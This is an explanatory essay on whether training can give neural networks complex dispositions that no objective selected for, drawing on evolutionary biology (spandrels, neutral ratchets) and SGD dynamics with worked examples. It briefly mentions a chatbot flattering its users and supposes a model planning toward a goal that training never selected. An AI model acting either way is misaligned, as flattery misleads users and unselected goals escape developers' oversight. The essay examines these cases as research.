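# Can training give AI models complex dispositions that no objective selected for?

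## What does it mean for training to select a disposition?

A neural network is a computer program that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights or more. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps so that the network does better on an objective, a quantity that training raises or lowers. The objective is usually a loss, a number that is larger when the network's outputs are further from the desired ones.

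People often explain a trained model's behavior by its objective. If a chatbot flatters its users, they usually guess that human raters gave flattering answers high marks. Adaptationist explanations in biology similarly assume that a trait exists because selection favored it. Critics have long objected that evolution also produces structure, some of it elaborate, that selection never favored. Training may likewise give a model dispositions, meaning stable tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, that its objective did nothing to encourage. Anyone who tries to predict a model's behavior from a description of its training has reason to care whether such dispositions can be complex and whether they could include anything like a goal.

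### From loss to weights

Each training step uses a gradient, a list with one slope for every weight. The slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a short distance against its slope, and the learning rate scales that distance. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too much computation, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent, which uses the gradient on a small random batch of examples instead. The random difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient is called gradient noise. A number called the seed fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its data.

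Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and an explicit penalty like this counts here as part of the objective.

Developers usually train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The score is called the reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), developers use this stage for complex reasoning and to align models with human values and safety protocols.

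Large networks have more weights than their objective can determine, so there are often ways to change many weights together that barely affect the loss. Such a change is called a flat direction. If a behavior varies along a flat direction, the objective does not determine that behavior.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

In the 1980s, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. According to *Fodor’s Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008), there is selection of a trait when individuals with it have a higher average fitness than individuals without it, and selection for the trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises, so a population that evolves hearts evolves both traits. There was selection of both, but selection for only the pumping, because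 the noise didn't help animals survive.

Sober's other illustration is a toy full of balls, in which the largest are red and the smallest are green. Shaking the toy makes the green balls fall through a series of holes to the bottom. The toy selects for smallness, and it selects the green balls only because they are the smallest.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, denied that natural selection can support the distinction. In *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, he asks whether selection favored polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings, and finds no theory that can answer. The two traits occur together in the Arctic, so choosing between them requires a claim about what would have happened if they had occurred separately. A breeder's intentions could ground such a claim, but natural selection has no intentions. In a 2010 book with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, Fodor added that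 no laws of selection could ground it either, because what helps a creature depends so heavily on context. Taken at face value, the book's argument implies that when two traits always occur together, selection is never for one but not the other, although Fodor later denied that the book says this.

*Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) replies that "selection for" is a causal notion, and that experiments routinely separate a cause from whatever occurs alongside it. An experimenter could stop a heart from pumping while it kept thumping, or muffle the thump while it kept pumping. Geneticists who find two genes always together can knock out one, then the other, then both. Although the experimenters have minds, the causal facts they discover are about a mindless process. Fodor had even conceded that the toy's structure determines what it sorts for, and Sober asks why the same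 could not be true of mechanisms in nature. This seems right about what the facts are, but it is less helpful to a biologist studying a population that died out long ago, because these experiments can no longer be run on it.

Sober's definition needs one adjustment for networks, because evolution works on a population of rivals while gradient descent works on a single set of weights. Training selected for a disposition if that disposition improved the objective and the updates strengthened it for that reason. Researchers who study networks are better placed than biologists because the mechanism of selection is fully known. If two traits always occur together in the training data, researchers can build data in which the traits occur separately and retrain from the same seed. For the largest models, the main obstacle is the cost of a second run.

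Developers' intentions do not settle what training selected for, even though developers resemble Fodor's breeder. A company may intend helpfulness, but the updates depend on the scores that answers actually received. A response to a kind of input that never came up in training cannot itself have improved the objective. At most, it is part of a broader disposition that did.

### A network with two weights

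A minimal example has two inputs and the output w1·x1 + w2·x2. Suppose that x1 equals x2 in every training example, and that the right answer is their common value. The loss then depends only on the sum w1 + w2, which should be 1. When both inputs are 1, the loss is ½(w1 + w2 − 1)².

If training starts at w1 = 0.5 and w2 = −0.1, the sum is 0.4, so the slope is −0.6 for both weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, both rise by 0.06, to (0.56, −0.04). The next step brings them to (0.608, 0.008). Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the sum and 1. Because both weights change by the same amount at each step, the difference between them stays at 0.6, and gradient descent converges to (0.8, 0.2).

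For the input (1, −1), which never appeared in training, the network outputs 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. No training example favored that output. Every pair of weights that sums to 1 has the same perfect loss, and depending on the pair, the output for (1, −1) could be any number. A run that started at (−0.1, 0.5) would have produced −0.6.

*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) gives the general theory for linear networks. It splits the weights into independent directions and shows that the influence of the starting point along each one shrinks in proportion to e^(−ct), where t is training time and c grows with how much the training inputs vary along that direction. Where the inputs do not vary at all, c is zero and the weights stay where they began, however long training lasts. The paper calls these directions a frozen subspace. In the example,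 the difference w1 − w2 is frozen and the sum is not. A linear network with 100 weights and 50 training examples has at least 50 frozen directions. In deep networks, which are not linear, directions are usually frozen only to some degree.

Weight decay would erase the leftover difference between the weights. With a decay setting of 0.1 and the same learning rate, each step removes 1 percent of the difference, so it halves about every 69 steps. The sum settles within about twenty steps at 0.95, slightly short of its target. Both weights end near 0.48, and the answer to (1, −1) goes to zero. Krogh and Hertz (1991) proved in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* that weight decay in linear networks suppresses irrelevant components by picking the smallest weight vector that solves the problem.

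Pretraining largely removes the direct contribution of a language model's initial random weights. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay and shows that this contribution falls exponentially with the number of steps. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expresses the trained weights as a shrinking fraction of the starting values plus the accumulated updates. At a constant learning rate, that fraction shrinks by a factor of e roughly every 1/(learning rate × weight decay) steps, which in several of the paper's runs was about a fifth of training. This leaves e^(−5) of the starting values at the end, or less than 1 percent. If the learning rate instead falls steadily to zero, as *Straight to Zero* recommends, about 8 percent remains. These figures cover only the direct contribution. Each update also depends on the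 current weights, so the starting values can affect the result of training even when almost none of their direct contribution remains.

Reinforcement learning differs because it starts from the pretrained weights and leaves most of them unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 5 to 30 percent of the weights change. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, changes 85 percent or more.

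Researchers disagree about why so few weights change. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Nearly all weights receive gradients, but at learning rates around three millionths, most updates are too small to register in a 16-bit number format. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding amplifies the effect, but that the cause is the updates' tendency to avoid the pretrained network's principal weights. Weight decay doesn't help under either explanation, because at that learning rate a decay of 0.1 would need over three million steps to shrink the weights substantially, far more than this stage of training normally lasts.

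The number of unchanged weights is a poor guide to how much behavior has changed, since small edits can have large effects. Still, a disposition can easily persist through reinforcement learning without having earned any reward there, and pretraining may have selected for it. A claim that "training selected" a trait is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the stage and the objective.

### Five origins

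The example, with small variations, contains all the ways in which a trait can arise.

| Origin | Why the trait is there | In the two-weight network | With a new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for | It improved the objective, and updates strengthened it for that reason | The sum of 1 | Returns |
| By-product | It came along with something selected | Part of the response to (1, 0) | Returns if the link holds |
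| Optimizer bias | The update rule, the architecture or the scheme for starting weights leads to one of several equally good solutions | Runs that start at (0, 0) end at (0.5, 0.5) | Returns |
| Leftover | The starting weights happened to contain it and nothing removed it | The difference of 0.6 | Changes |
| Neutral drift | Random pushes moved the weights among equally good solutions | A difference that wanders | Changes |

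Biologists also call by-products spandrels. In an experiment Fodor uses as an example, breeders selected silver foxes for tameness over some forty years, and the tame foxes came to share several other traits that nobody had bred for. In the network, the input (1, 0) never occurs in training, but the response to it rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as training corrects the sum. Half the sum contributes 0.5 of the final 0.8, and half the leftover difference contributes the other 0.3. Single traits often have mixed origins like this, so it can be a mistake to ask for *the* origin of a trait.

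Optimizer bias is easy to underestimate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a related example in which the weights must satisfy w1 + 2·w2 = 1. Gradient descent from zero ends at (0.2, 0.4). But if each weight is written as the square of another number, and those numbers are trained from tiny starting values, the result approaches (0, 0.5), a network that ignores its first input. The loss and the data are the same in both runs. An observer who saw only the second network might well conclude that training had penalized use of the first input.

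Drift needs randomness that acts along the flat direction. Random batches would not supply it in the two-weight network, because every example pushes both weights equally. But if each weight also received an independent random nudge at every step, typically of size 0.01, the difference between the weights would drift. The loss would keep pulling their sum back to 1 without affecting their difference, which would typically have drifted by about 1 after 5,000 steps.

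### Keeping a trait, and what counts as complex

The reason a trait persists can differ from the reason it arose. Brunet, Doolittle and Bielawski (2021) make this point about genomes in *The role of purifying selection*. Two parts of a cell may start interacting by accident, with no benefit. If the interaction happens to mask damage elsewhere, that damage can accumulate until the organism depends on the interaction. Selection then works against losing the interaction, even though it never favored its arrival. As more dependencies accumulate, the chance of reversing the steps in the right order becomes tiny. Theories of this kind are sometimes called constructive neutral evolution.

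Such a process is a ratchet because its steps are much easier to take than to undo. A ratchet can preserve a trait with any of the five origins. Suppose a later stage of training adds the input (1, −1) with a target of 1.2, along with a third weight v that multiplies the output on that input only. If training adjusts v alone, v settles at 2, because 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Removing the difference between w1 and w2 would now make the output on that input 0, whatever the value of v. The 0.6 difference began as a leftover, but the objective now keeps it in place.

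Complexity here means having many parts that depend on one another, so a single number that depends on one other number is far from complex. Every network has random quirks like this, which vary with the seed, but they are too simple and common to settle whether training can produce complex dispositions that no objective selected for. Chance alone rarely coordinates many parts. If each of ten parts independently has a one in ten chance of taking a suitable value, all ten will do so about once in ten billion draws. An unselected complex disposition would need some process that builds up dependencies over time.

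Elaborate behavior also would not show that a complex disposition arose without selection. Suppose a model learned to plan because planning earned reward, but its random starting weights determined which of two equally rewarded goals it plans toward. Training selected for the planning but not for that particular goal. This is a weaker result than complex organization that no objective selected for, though it may be no less serious for people affected by the model's plans.

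## How can evolution build complexity that was never selected?

Adaptationists have a strong argument that complex traits can't be by-products. An eye has many parts that work together to do one job, and damage to almost any of them ruins its function. Random changes would almost never assemble an eye, and they would soon ruin an existing one if nothing preserved it. On this view, the thump of a heart may be a side effect, but anything as intricate, fragile and useful as an eye or an immune system must exist because selection favored it.

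The usefulness of an eye is good evidence of selection. Harm to the organism when a part breaks is weaker evidence, because it shows that selection preserves the part today, but the part may have arisen before anything depended on it. The number of parts is evidence only if no process other than selection can add parts one at a time.

### Spandrels

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin, is the best-known attack on adaptationism. It begins with St. Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. The arches leave four tapering triangular spaces between them, called spandrels. Any dome mounted on arches like these creates such spaces, and the artists used them for mosaics. Each mosaic fits its space so well that a visitor might mistakenly think the architecture existed for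 the sake of the pictures.

Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists often mistake a trait's present use for the reason it arose. For example, a museum label suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to help it stand up. Perhaps it did, but its ancestors had longer front legs, which may simply have shrunk as the head and hind limbs grew.

Gould and Lewontin also objected that biologists rarely test adaptive stories in ways that could prove them wrong. One researcher placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males were most aggressive the first time, both to the dummy and to their own mates. The researcher concluded that males guard against infidelity when it could still reduce the number of offspring they father. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males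 might have recognized the dummy on later visits. The researcher could have tested this by showing the dummy to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid. Another team repeated the work with a related species, found no aggression toward mates after males met the dummy, and proposed another adaptive story to explain both results.

The paper started a long and sometimes bitter dispute. *The Elephant and the Spandrel* describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's exchanges with both men as among the testier in recent evolutionary biology. Some critics said the spaces in St. Mark's are pendentives, not true spandrels, while others said they are adaptations. In *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, Gould (1997) replied that their number and roughly triangular shape are inevitable results of the architecture, whatever they are called.

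That reply is fair, but it defends only something simple. The unavoidable part of the cathedral is four triangles, and designers made the elaborate mosaics. Koonin (2016), in *Splendor and misery of adaptation, or the importance of neutral null*, sympathizes with Gould and Lewontin but admits that clear-cut biological spandrels are notoriously hard to find. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* offers a recent candidate. In its mathematical model, selection acts directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, and human-sized brains evolve as a by-product, along with a long childhood. If the model is right, a by-product can be very important, but the result concerns the brain's size and doesn't explain how its circuits came to be organized. Spandrels alone therefore don't defeat the argument from complexity.

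### How a useful part comes to need a useless one

Constructive neutral evolution is a more direct challenge, because it describes how unselected dependencies can accumulate. The molecular biologist Arlin Stoltzfus proposed the theory under that name in 1999. Stoltzfus (2012), in *Constructive neutral evolution*, restates it and explains where its direction comes from. The basic process needs only two proteins, A and B:

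1. A does a necessary job by itself.
2. A happens to bind to B. The binding has no effect on fitness, and neither would losing it.
3. A mutation damages A. Without B this would harm the organism, but B holds A in working shape, so the mutation is harmless and can spread by chance.
4. A now works only when bound to B. Selection removes any later mutation that breaks the binding.

The organism can do exactly what it could before, but it now needs two parts for a job that one part used to do.

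In the theory's terms, the binding in step 2 is an excess capacity, and in step 3 it masks the damage to A. The process also needs some kinds of change to be more common than others. This is true of proteins because there are many more ways to damage a protein than to repair it. Selection must then act against losing whatever has become necessary. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) also lists random drift, through which a harmless mutation in one individual can become the norm.

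In constructive neutral evolution, the mechanism that compensates for damage is already present when the damage occurs. In older explanations of elaborate machinery, the damage comes first and selection then favors a mechanism that compensates for it, so the organism has to survive a period when it is worse off.

"Neutral" here also covers slightly harmful changes. Koonin explains that a mutation's fate depends on its effect on fitness multiplied by the effective population size, which is roughly the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation. If the product is far above 1, selection determines whether the mutation spreads, and if it is below 1, chance does. The effective population size is about a billion in bacteria and similar organisms, but only about 10,000 to 100,000 in animals. For a mutation that lowers fitness by one part in a million, the product is 1,000 in the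 bacteria and at most 0.1 in the animals. Selection would reliably remove the mutation from the bacteria, but it could spread by chance in the animals. Koonin uses this difference to explain why bacterial genomes contain almost no useless DNA while animal genomes contain a great deal.

### A ratchet with 20 sites

A lucky repair could undo a single dependency, but undoing many is much harder. Suppose B can mask damage at 20 separate sites in A, and in any period a free site is nine times as likely to become dependent on B as a dependent site is to become free again. In the long run, each site is dependent 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent, of the time, so on average 18 of the 20 are dependent. A can do without B only when all 20 are free at once, which has a probability of (1/10)^20, or 10^−20.

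The pull toward dependence is strongest at the start:

| Dependent sites | Relative rate of gaining another | Relative rate of losing one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 0 |
| 1 | 171 | 1 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 |

No site is permanently locked, and single repairs keep happening. If a free site has a 0.9 percent chance of becoming dependent in each period, and a dependent site has a 0.1 percent chance of becoming free, the expected number of dependent sites reaches 9 after about 69 periods and then levels off toward 18.

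This kind of ratchet would work even without the ninefold bias. If changes in both directions were equally likely, about 10 of the 20 sites would be dependent on average. All 20 would be independent only about one time in a million, because that is just one of about a million possible arrangements. Stoltzfus compares this to the power cords under a desk, which start out untangled but have far more ways to become tangled than to become untangled again.

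The biological counterpart in that comparison comes from ciliates, single-celled organisms that keep a working copy of their genes separate from the copy they pass on. In some ciliates, the inherited copy of a gene is in pieces and out of order, and the cell reassembles it when making the working copy. A gene in six pieces has 23,040 possible arrangements, including those with pieces back to front, and only one is the original. Once a cell can reassemble genes, further scrambling does no harm. In Stoltzfus's example of a gene with three pieces and one inversion, there is one further inversion that would restore the order and four that would scramble the gene more. Extensive scrambling could still be undone, since a cell could in principle copy an intact working gene back into the inherited set.

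Stoltzfus also expresses the bias as a formula. The relative rate of two kinds of change equals the ratio of how often they arise multiplied by the ratio of their chances of spreading. The second ratio is 1 when both changes are neutral or when both are equally beneficial for some unrelated reason, so in either case only the first ratio matters. For example, someone who moves the printer to make room for the mouse improves the desk and still tangles the cords. The individual steps therefore need not be neutral, as long as selection does not act on the tangle itself. This means the theory could apply to more of training, where most updates respond to the objective in some way.

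The ratchet avoids the improbability of pure chance because the dependencies arise one at a time and mostly stay. However, it gives A no new ability, so it can explain why an old job needs so many parts but not how an eye came to see. The adaptationist argument still holds for new abilities like sight, although structure that accumulated neutrally may later be selected for a new use.

The 20-site example also generously assumes that B can mask damage at every site and that keeping B does not reduce fitness. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues list the limits and drawbacks of excess capacity among the theory's open questions and describe the theory as still largely verbal. If the binding reduced fitness enough, selection could remove it before the first dependency formed.

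### Evidence from molecules

The most direct evidence comes from the V-ATPase, a pump that moves protons across membranes inside cells. Part of the pump is a ring of proteins. In fungi the ring contains three related kinds of protein, whereas its distant ancestor had two. In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012) inferred the sequences of the extinct proteins from those of living species. They then built the genes and put them into yeast that lacked parts of its own ring. Without those parts, yeast can't grow when calcium levels are high.

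One ancestral protein restored growth when either of its two modern descendants was missing, and partly restored it when both were missing, which neither descendant could do. The gene for this protein duplicated, and each copy then lost a different surface for attaching to neighboring proteins in a ring, so the ring came to need both. Finnigan and colleagues put one historical mutation from each lineage into the ancestral protein, and these two mutations were enough to make the three-part ring necessary. They found no apparent new function.

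This is strong evidence that simple losses can make a machine more complex, but weaker evidence that selection played no part. The ancestral protein worked only partially in yeast lacking both descendants, perhaps because it fits poorly with modern partners or because having two specialized copies has some benefit. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* found at least eight other duplications that resemble the fungal one. A neutral process that is likely to occur would produce such repetition, but so would a hidden advantage. In *A ratchet for protein complexity*, a commentary on the yeast experiments, Doolittle (2012) concedes that nobody can ever rule out a subtle advantage, but considers neutrality the most justifiable default.

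Other evidence suggests that this kind of dependence is widespread. Many proteins work in groups even though the grouping has no known function. UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity* describes an explanation from the biologists Georg Hochberg and Joseph Thornton, who call it a hydrophobic ratchet. Mutations tend to introduce water-repelling building blocks into proteins. On an exposed surface, these building blocks make a protein unstable or cause it to clump, so selection removes the mutations. Where two proteins touch, the surface is hidden from water, so the same mutations do no harm and accumulate until neither protein can safely exist alone.

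Hochberg, Thornton and their colleagues tested this on steroid hormone receptors, proteins that respond to hormones such as estrogen. They reconstructed ancestral receptors and studied a contact surface that had lasted for hundreds of millions of years. The surface did not detectably contribute to the receptors' function, but exposing it to water made the proteins less stable and caused them to clump. The researchers then examined a database of hundreds of families of protein complexes and found signs of the ratchet in most of them. The ratchet can explain why the complexes persist, but these signs are less informative about why the proteins first came together. Coming together may sometimes have been useful. According to UChicago Medicine, Thornton thinks other kinds of interaction may have become entrenched in the same way, but that remains to be tested.

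RNA editing is the theory's most extreme example. Kinetoplastids are single-celled organisms, some of them parasites, in which many genes of the mitochondria (the cell's power plants) lack letters that the finished message needs. A large molecular apparatus inserts the missing letters into the RNA copy, using short guide RNAs as templates, and the cell then makes an ordinary protein from it. In the neutral account, the editing apparatus existed first and made deletions in the genes harmless. Stoltzfus describes a stretch with 30 positions where such a deletion could occur. After the first deletion, one change would reverse it, while 29 others would make the gene more dependent on editing. In rival accounts, the deletions came first, perhaps while some temporary condition hid their effects, and selection then favored editing. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that the neutral case here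 depends more on logic than on experiment.

The same review describes a contrasting case, hemoglobin, which carries oxygen in blood. Reconstructions of its ancestors suggest that the first pairing of its units may have been neutral. The next step, from two units to four, was immediately beneficial because the units began to cooperate. So such experiments can detect an advantage when there is one, and a single molecule can evolve through both neutral and beneficial steps.

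The experiments described here concern only molecules. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit, 2025) argues that the same process also makes organisms' behavior more complex. Such behavior would be the closest biological parallel to a complex disposition that no objective selected for, but this argument has much less experimental support than the molecular theory.

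### Should neutrality be the default?

Because a hidden advantage is so hard to rule out, biologists also dispute who should bear the burden of proof. Koonin wants neutral evolution to be the null hypothesis, so that a biologist who thinks a trait is an adaptation would have to show that neutral processes can't account for it. The idea also has roots among selectionists. *The Elephant and the Spandrel* notes that George Williams, a leading theorist of adaptation, called adaptation an "onerous concept" that biologists should not use unnecessarily.

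Koonin's strongest example is the human genome. ENCODE, a large project to catalog the genome's working parts, announced that 80 percent of the genome was functional, partly on the grounds that cells copy nearly all of it into RNA at some level. But estimates based on how well evolution has conserved the sequences suggest that selection acts on only 6 to 9 percent of mammalian DNA. Cells may copy much of the rest into RNA only because selection is too weak to stop them. If so, researchers who assume that every part of the genome has a function will waste time looking for functions that don't exist.

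Alexey Kondrashov, an evolutionary biologist whose referee report appears with Stoltzfus's article, saw less value in the debate. He fully accepted the claim that neutral changes can produce something new, but complained that the article offered general reasoning instead of precise, falsifiable statements, and that professionals already believe in mutation, selection and drift. Stoltzfus replied that biologists still disagree about what those ideas imply. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues list features that are candidates for constructive neutral evolution, and for most of them also cite published selective explanations.

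Assuming that a complex feature evolved neutrally until there is evidence of selection is a sensible guard against easy stories about adaptation, but it is not evidence of how common neutral complexity is. Failing to find an advantage means little if the experiment could have missed a small one. It also makes sense for the default to depend on the case. Koonin ties expectations to population size, and before any testing, a neutral explanation is far more plausible for an extra protein in an animal cell than for an eye.

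### How far gradient descent resembles evolution

Neural networks can learn by a process that looks much more like evolution than gradient descent does. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a simple version. At each step, the procedure adds an independent random number, typically of size σ, to every weight. It keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection.

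Downhill changes survive slightly more often than uphill ones, and the imbalance grows with the slope. When the mutations are very small, the procedure amounts to gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise of variance σ² on each weight at each step. Averaging over many runs cancels the noise and leaves only the descent. The result is similar when the procedure accepts no uphill changes, except that the average step hardly depends on the slope.

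The formula also includes neutral drift. Along a flat direction, the slope is zero and only the noise remains, so the difference between the weights in the two-weight network would drift here too.

Whitelam and colleagues' result requires only one network, so the lack of a population does not by itself separate training from evolution. The equivalence is exact only as the mutations shrink toward zero, and it excludes more elaborate schemes in which populations exchange information. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, reach a related result for algorithms that try many random changes and keep the best. As the number of tries grows and the steps shrink, the average update approaches that of stochastic gradient descent. Having fewer tries acts like adding noise.

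These limits are far from practical conditions. By Kucharavy and colleagues' formula, a random direction in a network with 1,000 weights falls within 60 degrees of the gradient less than once in 10^60 tries. Gradient descent calculates the gradient at every step. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and the excess of damaging ones helps drive the biological ratchet. Gradient updates have no such excess by default, because each one moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch. But if B completely masks the damage to A, repairing A doesn't lower the loss, so gradient descent has no tendency to repair it. Masking could therefore work in a network much as it does in a cell, but a bias toward damage would need another source, such as gradient noise or weight decay.

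In animals, a harmful trait can escape selection if the harm is small enough for chance to overwhelm it. How small depends on population size. Gradient descent has no population and so no equivalent threshold. Apart from rounding, even a slight slope moves the weights a little at every step. Weight decay also acts on every weight all the time, so excess capacity that animals could carry for millions of years might shrink away in a network. Evolution can add parts by duplicating genes, while most training runs keep the number of weights fixed. A ratchet in a network, if there is one, would therefore have to build complexity from new dependencies among parts that were there from the beginning.

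## Where does the noise in training push a network?

A mutation can strike any site in a genome, including sites that do nothing, so neutral sites keep changing. Gradient noise is more limited because each update averages the gradients of the examples in a batch. If no example's gradient has a component along some direction in weight space, the average has none either, and training never moves the weights in that direction. This is why random batches could not change the difference between the weights in the two-weight network.

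When a network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs and the loss is the squared error, the loss can stay constant along a direction only if the output on every training example stays constant too. So no single example's loss has a slope along any flat direction.

Gradient noise causes neutral drift only if the examples push the weights in opposite directions and cancel only on average. Suppose half the examples have a slope of +1 along a flat direction and half have a slope of −1. With a learning rate of 0.01 and one example per batch, each step moves the weights by 0.01 in either direction, and after 10,000 steps they are typically a distance of 1 from where they started. In batches of 100, the slopes mostly cancel, which reduces the distance to about 0.1. If every batch contains all the data, the slopes cancel exactly and the weights do not move.

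Under a squared loss, the noise also disappears once a network fits every example perfectly, because each example's gradient is then zero. Language models never reach a perfect fit in pretraining, because the same text can be followed by many different words.

### An equation for stochastic gradient descent

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, approximate many steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a continuous equation, in which θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate and b for the number of examples in a batch:

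dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/b) · S(θ) dW

One training step lasts a time η. The first term is ordinary descent along the full gradient, ∇L. In the second term, dW is random motion with mean zero, and S(θ) describes how much the gradients of single examples vary and in which directions. The equation matches the mean and variance of SGD's steps, but it is not an exact limit of SGD.

Mathematicians call the first term the "drift" and the second the "diffusion". Biologists use "drift" to mean undirected change, which is much closer to the mathematicians' diffusion. In what follows, "neutral drift" has the biologists' meaning.

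S depends on the weights θ, so the noise is stronger at some weights than at others, which can turn random pushes into directed motion. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which noise that varied with the weights biased training toward minima with less noise, while noise of uniform size did not. Whitelam and colleagues analyzed random mutations of uniform size, so their results don't cover this effect.

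### How random errors produce directed motion

A network with the output w1·w2·x shows how this works. Let its only input be 1, with a target of 1. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 1) and (2, 0.5). Let z be the learning rate times the current error. Gradient descent changes w1 to w1 − z·w2 and w2 to w2 − z·w1, so

new (w1² − w2²) = (1 − z²) × old (w1² − w2²).

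Label noise adds a fresh random error of +1 or −1 to the target at every step. The sign of z keeps changing, so the pushes roughly cancel. But the imbalance between the weights shrinks in proportion to z², which is never negative, so almost every step reduces it. A network that starts at (2, 0.5) therefore moves toward (1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.01, each step shrinks the imbalance by about 1/10,000, so it halves roughly every 7,000 steps. Without label noise, the error at (2, 0.5) is zero and the weights stay there.

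The solution at (1, 1) is also the flattest. Sharpness measures how steeply the loss curves upward around a solution, summed over all directions. For a perfect pair in this network, it equals w1² + w2², which is 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 1).

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. SGD with label noise behaves as if it minimized L + λR, where L is the training loss and R is a penalty on sharpness. The penalty's weight is λ = ησ²/b, where η is the learning rate, σ is the typical size of the label noise and b is the batch size. Larger learning rates and smaller batches therefore strengthen the penalty. For small learning rates, R is about a quarter of the sharpness.

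Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, describe how noise quickly shakes the weights back and forth across a valley of good solutions. Because the valley's shape changes along its length, the shaking also moves the weights slowly along the floor. The speed of this movement is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so a learning rate ten times smaller makes it about a hundred times slower.

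This slow motion can have large effects. Li and colleagues studied a problem with d inputs, of which only κ matter. The number of examples needed to learn the right answer grows like κ times the logarithm of d with label noise, but like d with plain gradient descent from large starting weights.

*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that label noise leads all the neurons in certain two-layer networks to respond identically to any given training example by the end of training. The proof applies when there are at least as many input dimensions as training examples. For instance, if each neuron cubes its input and the outputs of 1,000 neurons must add up to 8, the flattest solution gives every neuron an input of 0.2. In experiments with more examples than dimensions, the neurons instead formed a few clusters.

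However, label noise is a special case. Practitioners sometimes add it on purpose. Ordinary SGD has only the noise from random batches, and Damian and colleagues point out that it stays stuck if it starts at a poor solution that fits every example.

Noise does not always lead to flatter solutions. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that among equally good solutions, SGD moves toward those where the batch gradients fluctuate least. In their model, a linear network with several outputs, these are the flattest solutions only if the labels are equally noisy for every output. If some outputs have much noisier labels than others, training can end at an arbitrarily sharp solution. Experiments with several kinds of network, including transformers (the type behind language models), also gave sharper solutions as the label noise became more uneven.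 Switching to full batches stopped the sharpening, which is good evidence that batch noise caused it.

The direction of the bias also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) shows that under label noise, Adam reduces a different measure of sharpness than SGD does. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that with Muon, a newer optimizer, noise from small batches restores a bias toward simple solutions.

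All of this is optimizer bias, even though randomness drives it. In Xu and colleagues' model, the final sharpness does not depend on the starting weights, so a new seed would give the same sharpness.

### How noise can erase a neuron

Noise can also remove parts of a network that would lower the loss. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the weight's average over many runs grows. But one rise and one fall multiply the weight by 0.9, so it shrinks in a typical run.

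Geometric Brownian motion is the continuous version of this process:

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dW

Here the loss pushes the weight away from zero at rate μ and the noise has strength ζ, both in proportion to the weight's size. Over a short time dt, the weight changes by a fraction x, whose mean is μ dt and whose mean square is ζ² dt. Because log(1 + x) is about x − x²/2, the logarithm of the weight changes on average by (μ − ζ²/2) dt. If ζ² is greater than 2μ, this average is negative, so a typical weight shrinks toward zero even though the loss pushes it away.

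With μ = 0.1, a weight that starts at 1 has these values after 50 units of time:

| Noise ζ | Rate of change of the logarithm | Typical (median) weight | Average over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 148 | 148 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 55 | 148 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 0.6 | −0.08 | 0.018 | 148 |

At ζ = 0.6, a few enormous runs keep the average at 148 while almost all the others head toward zero.

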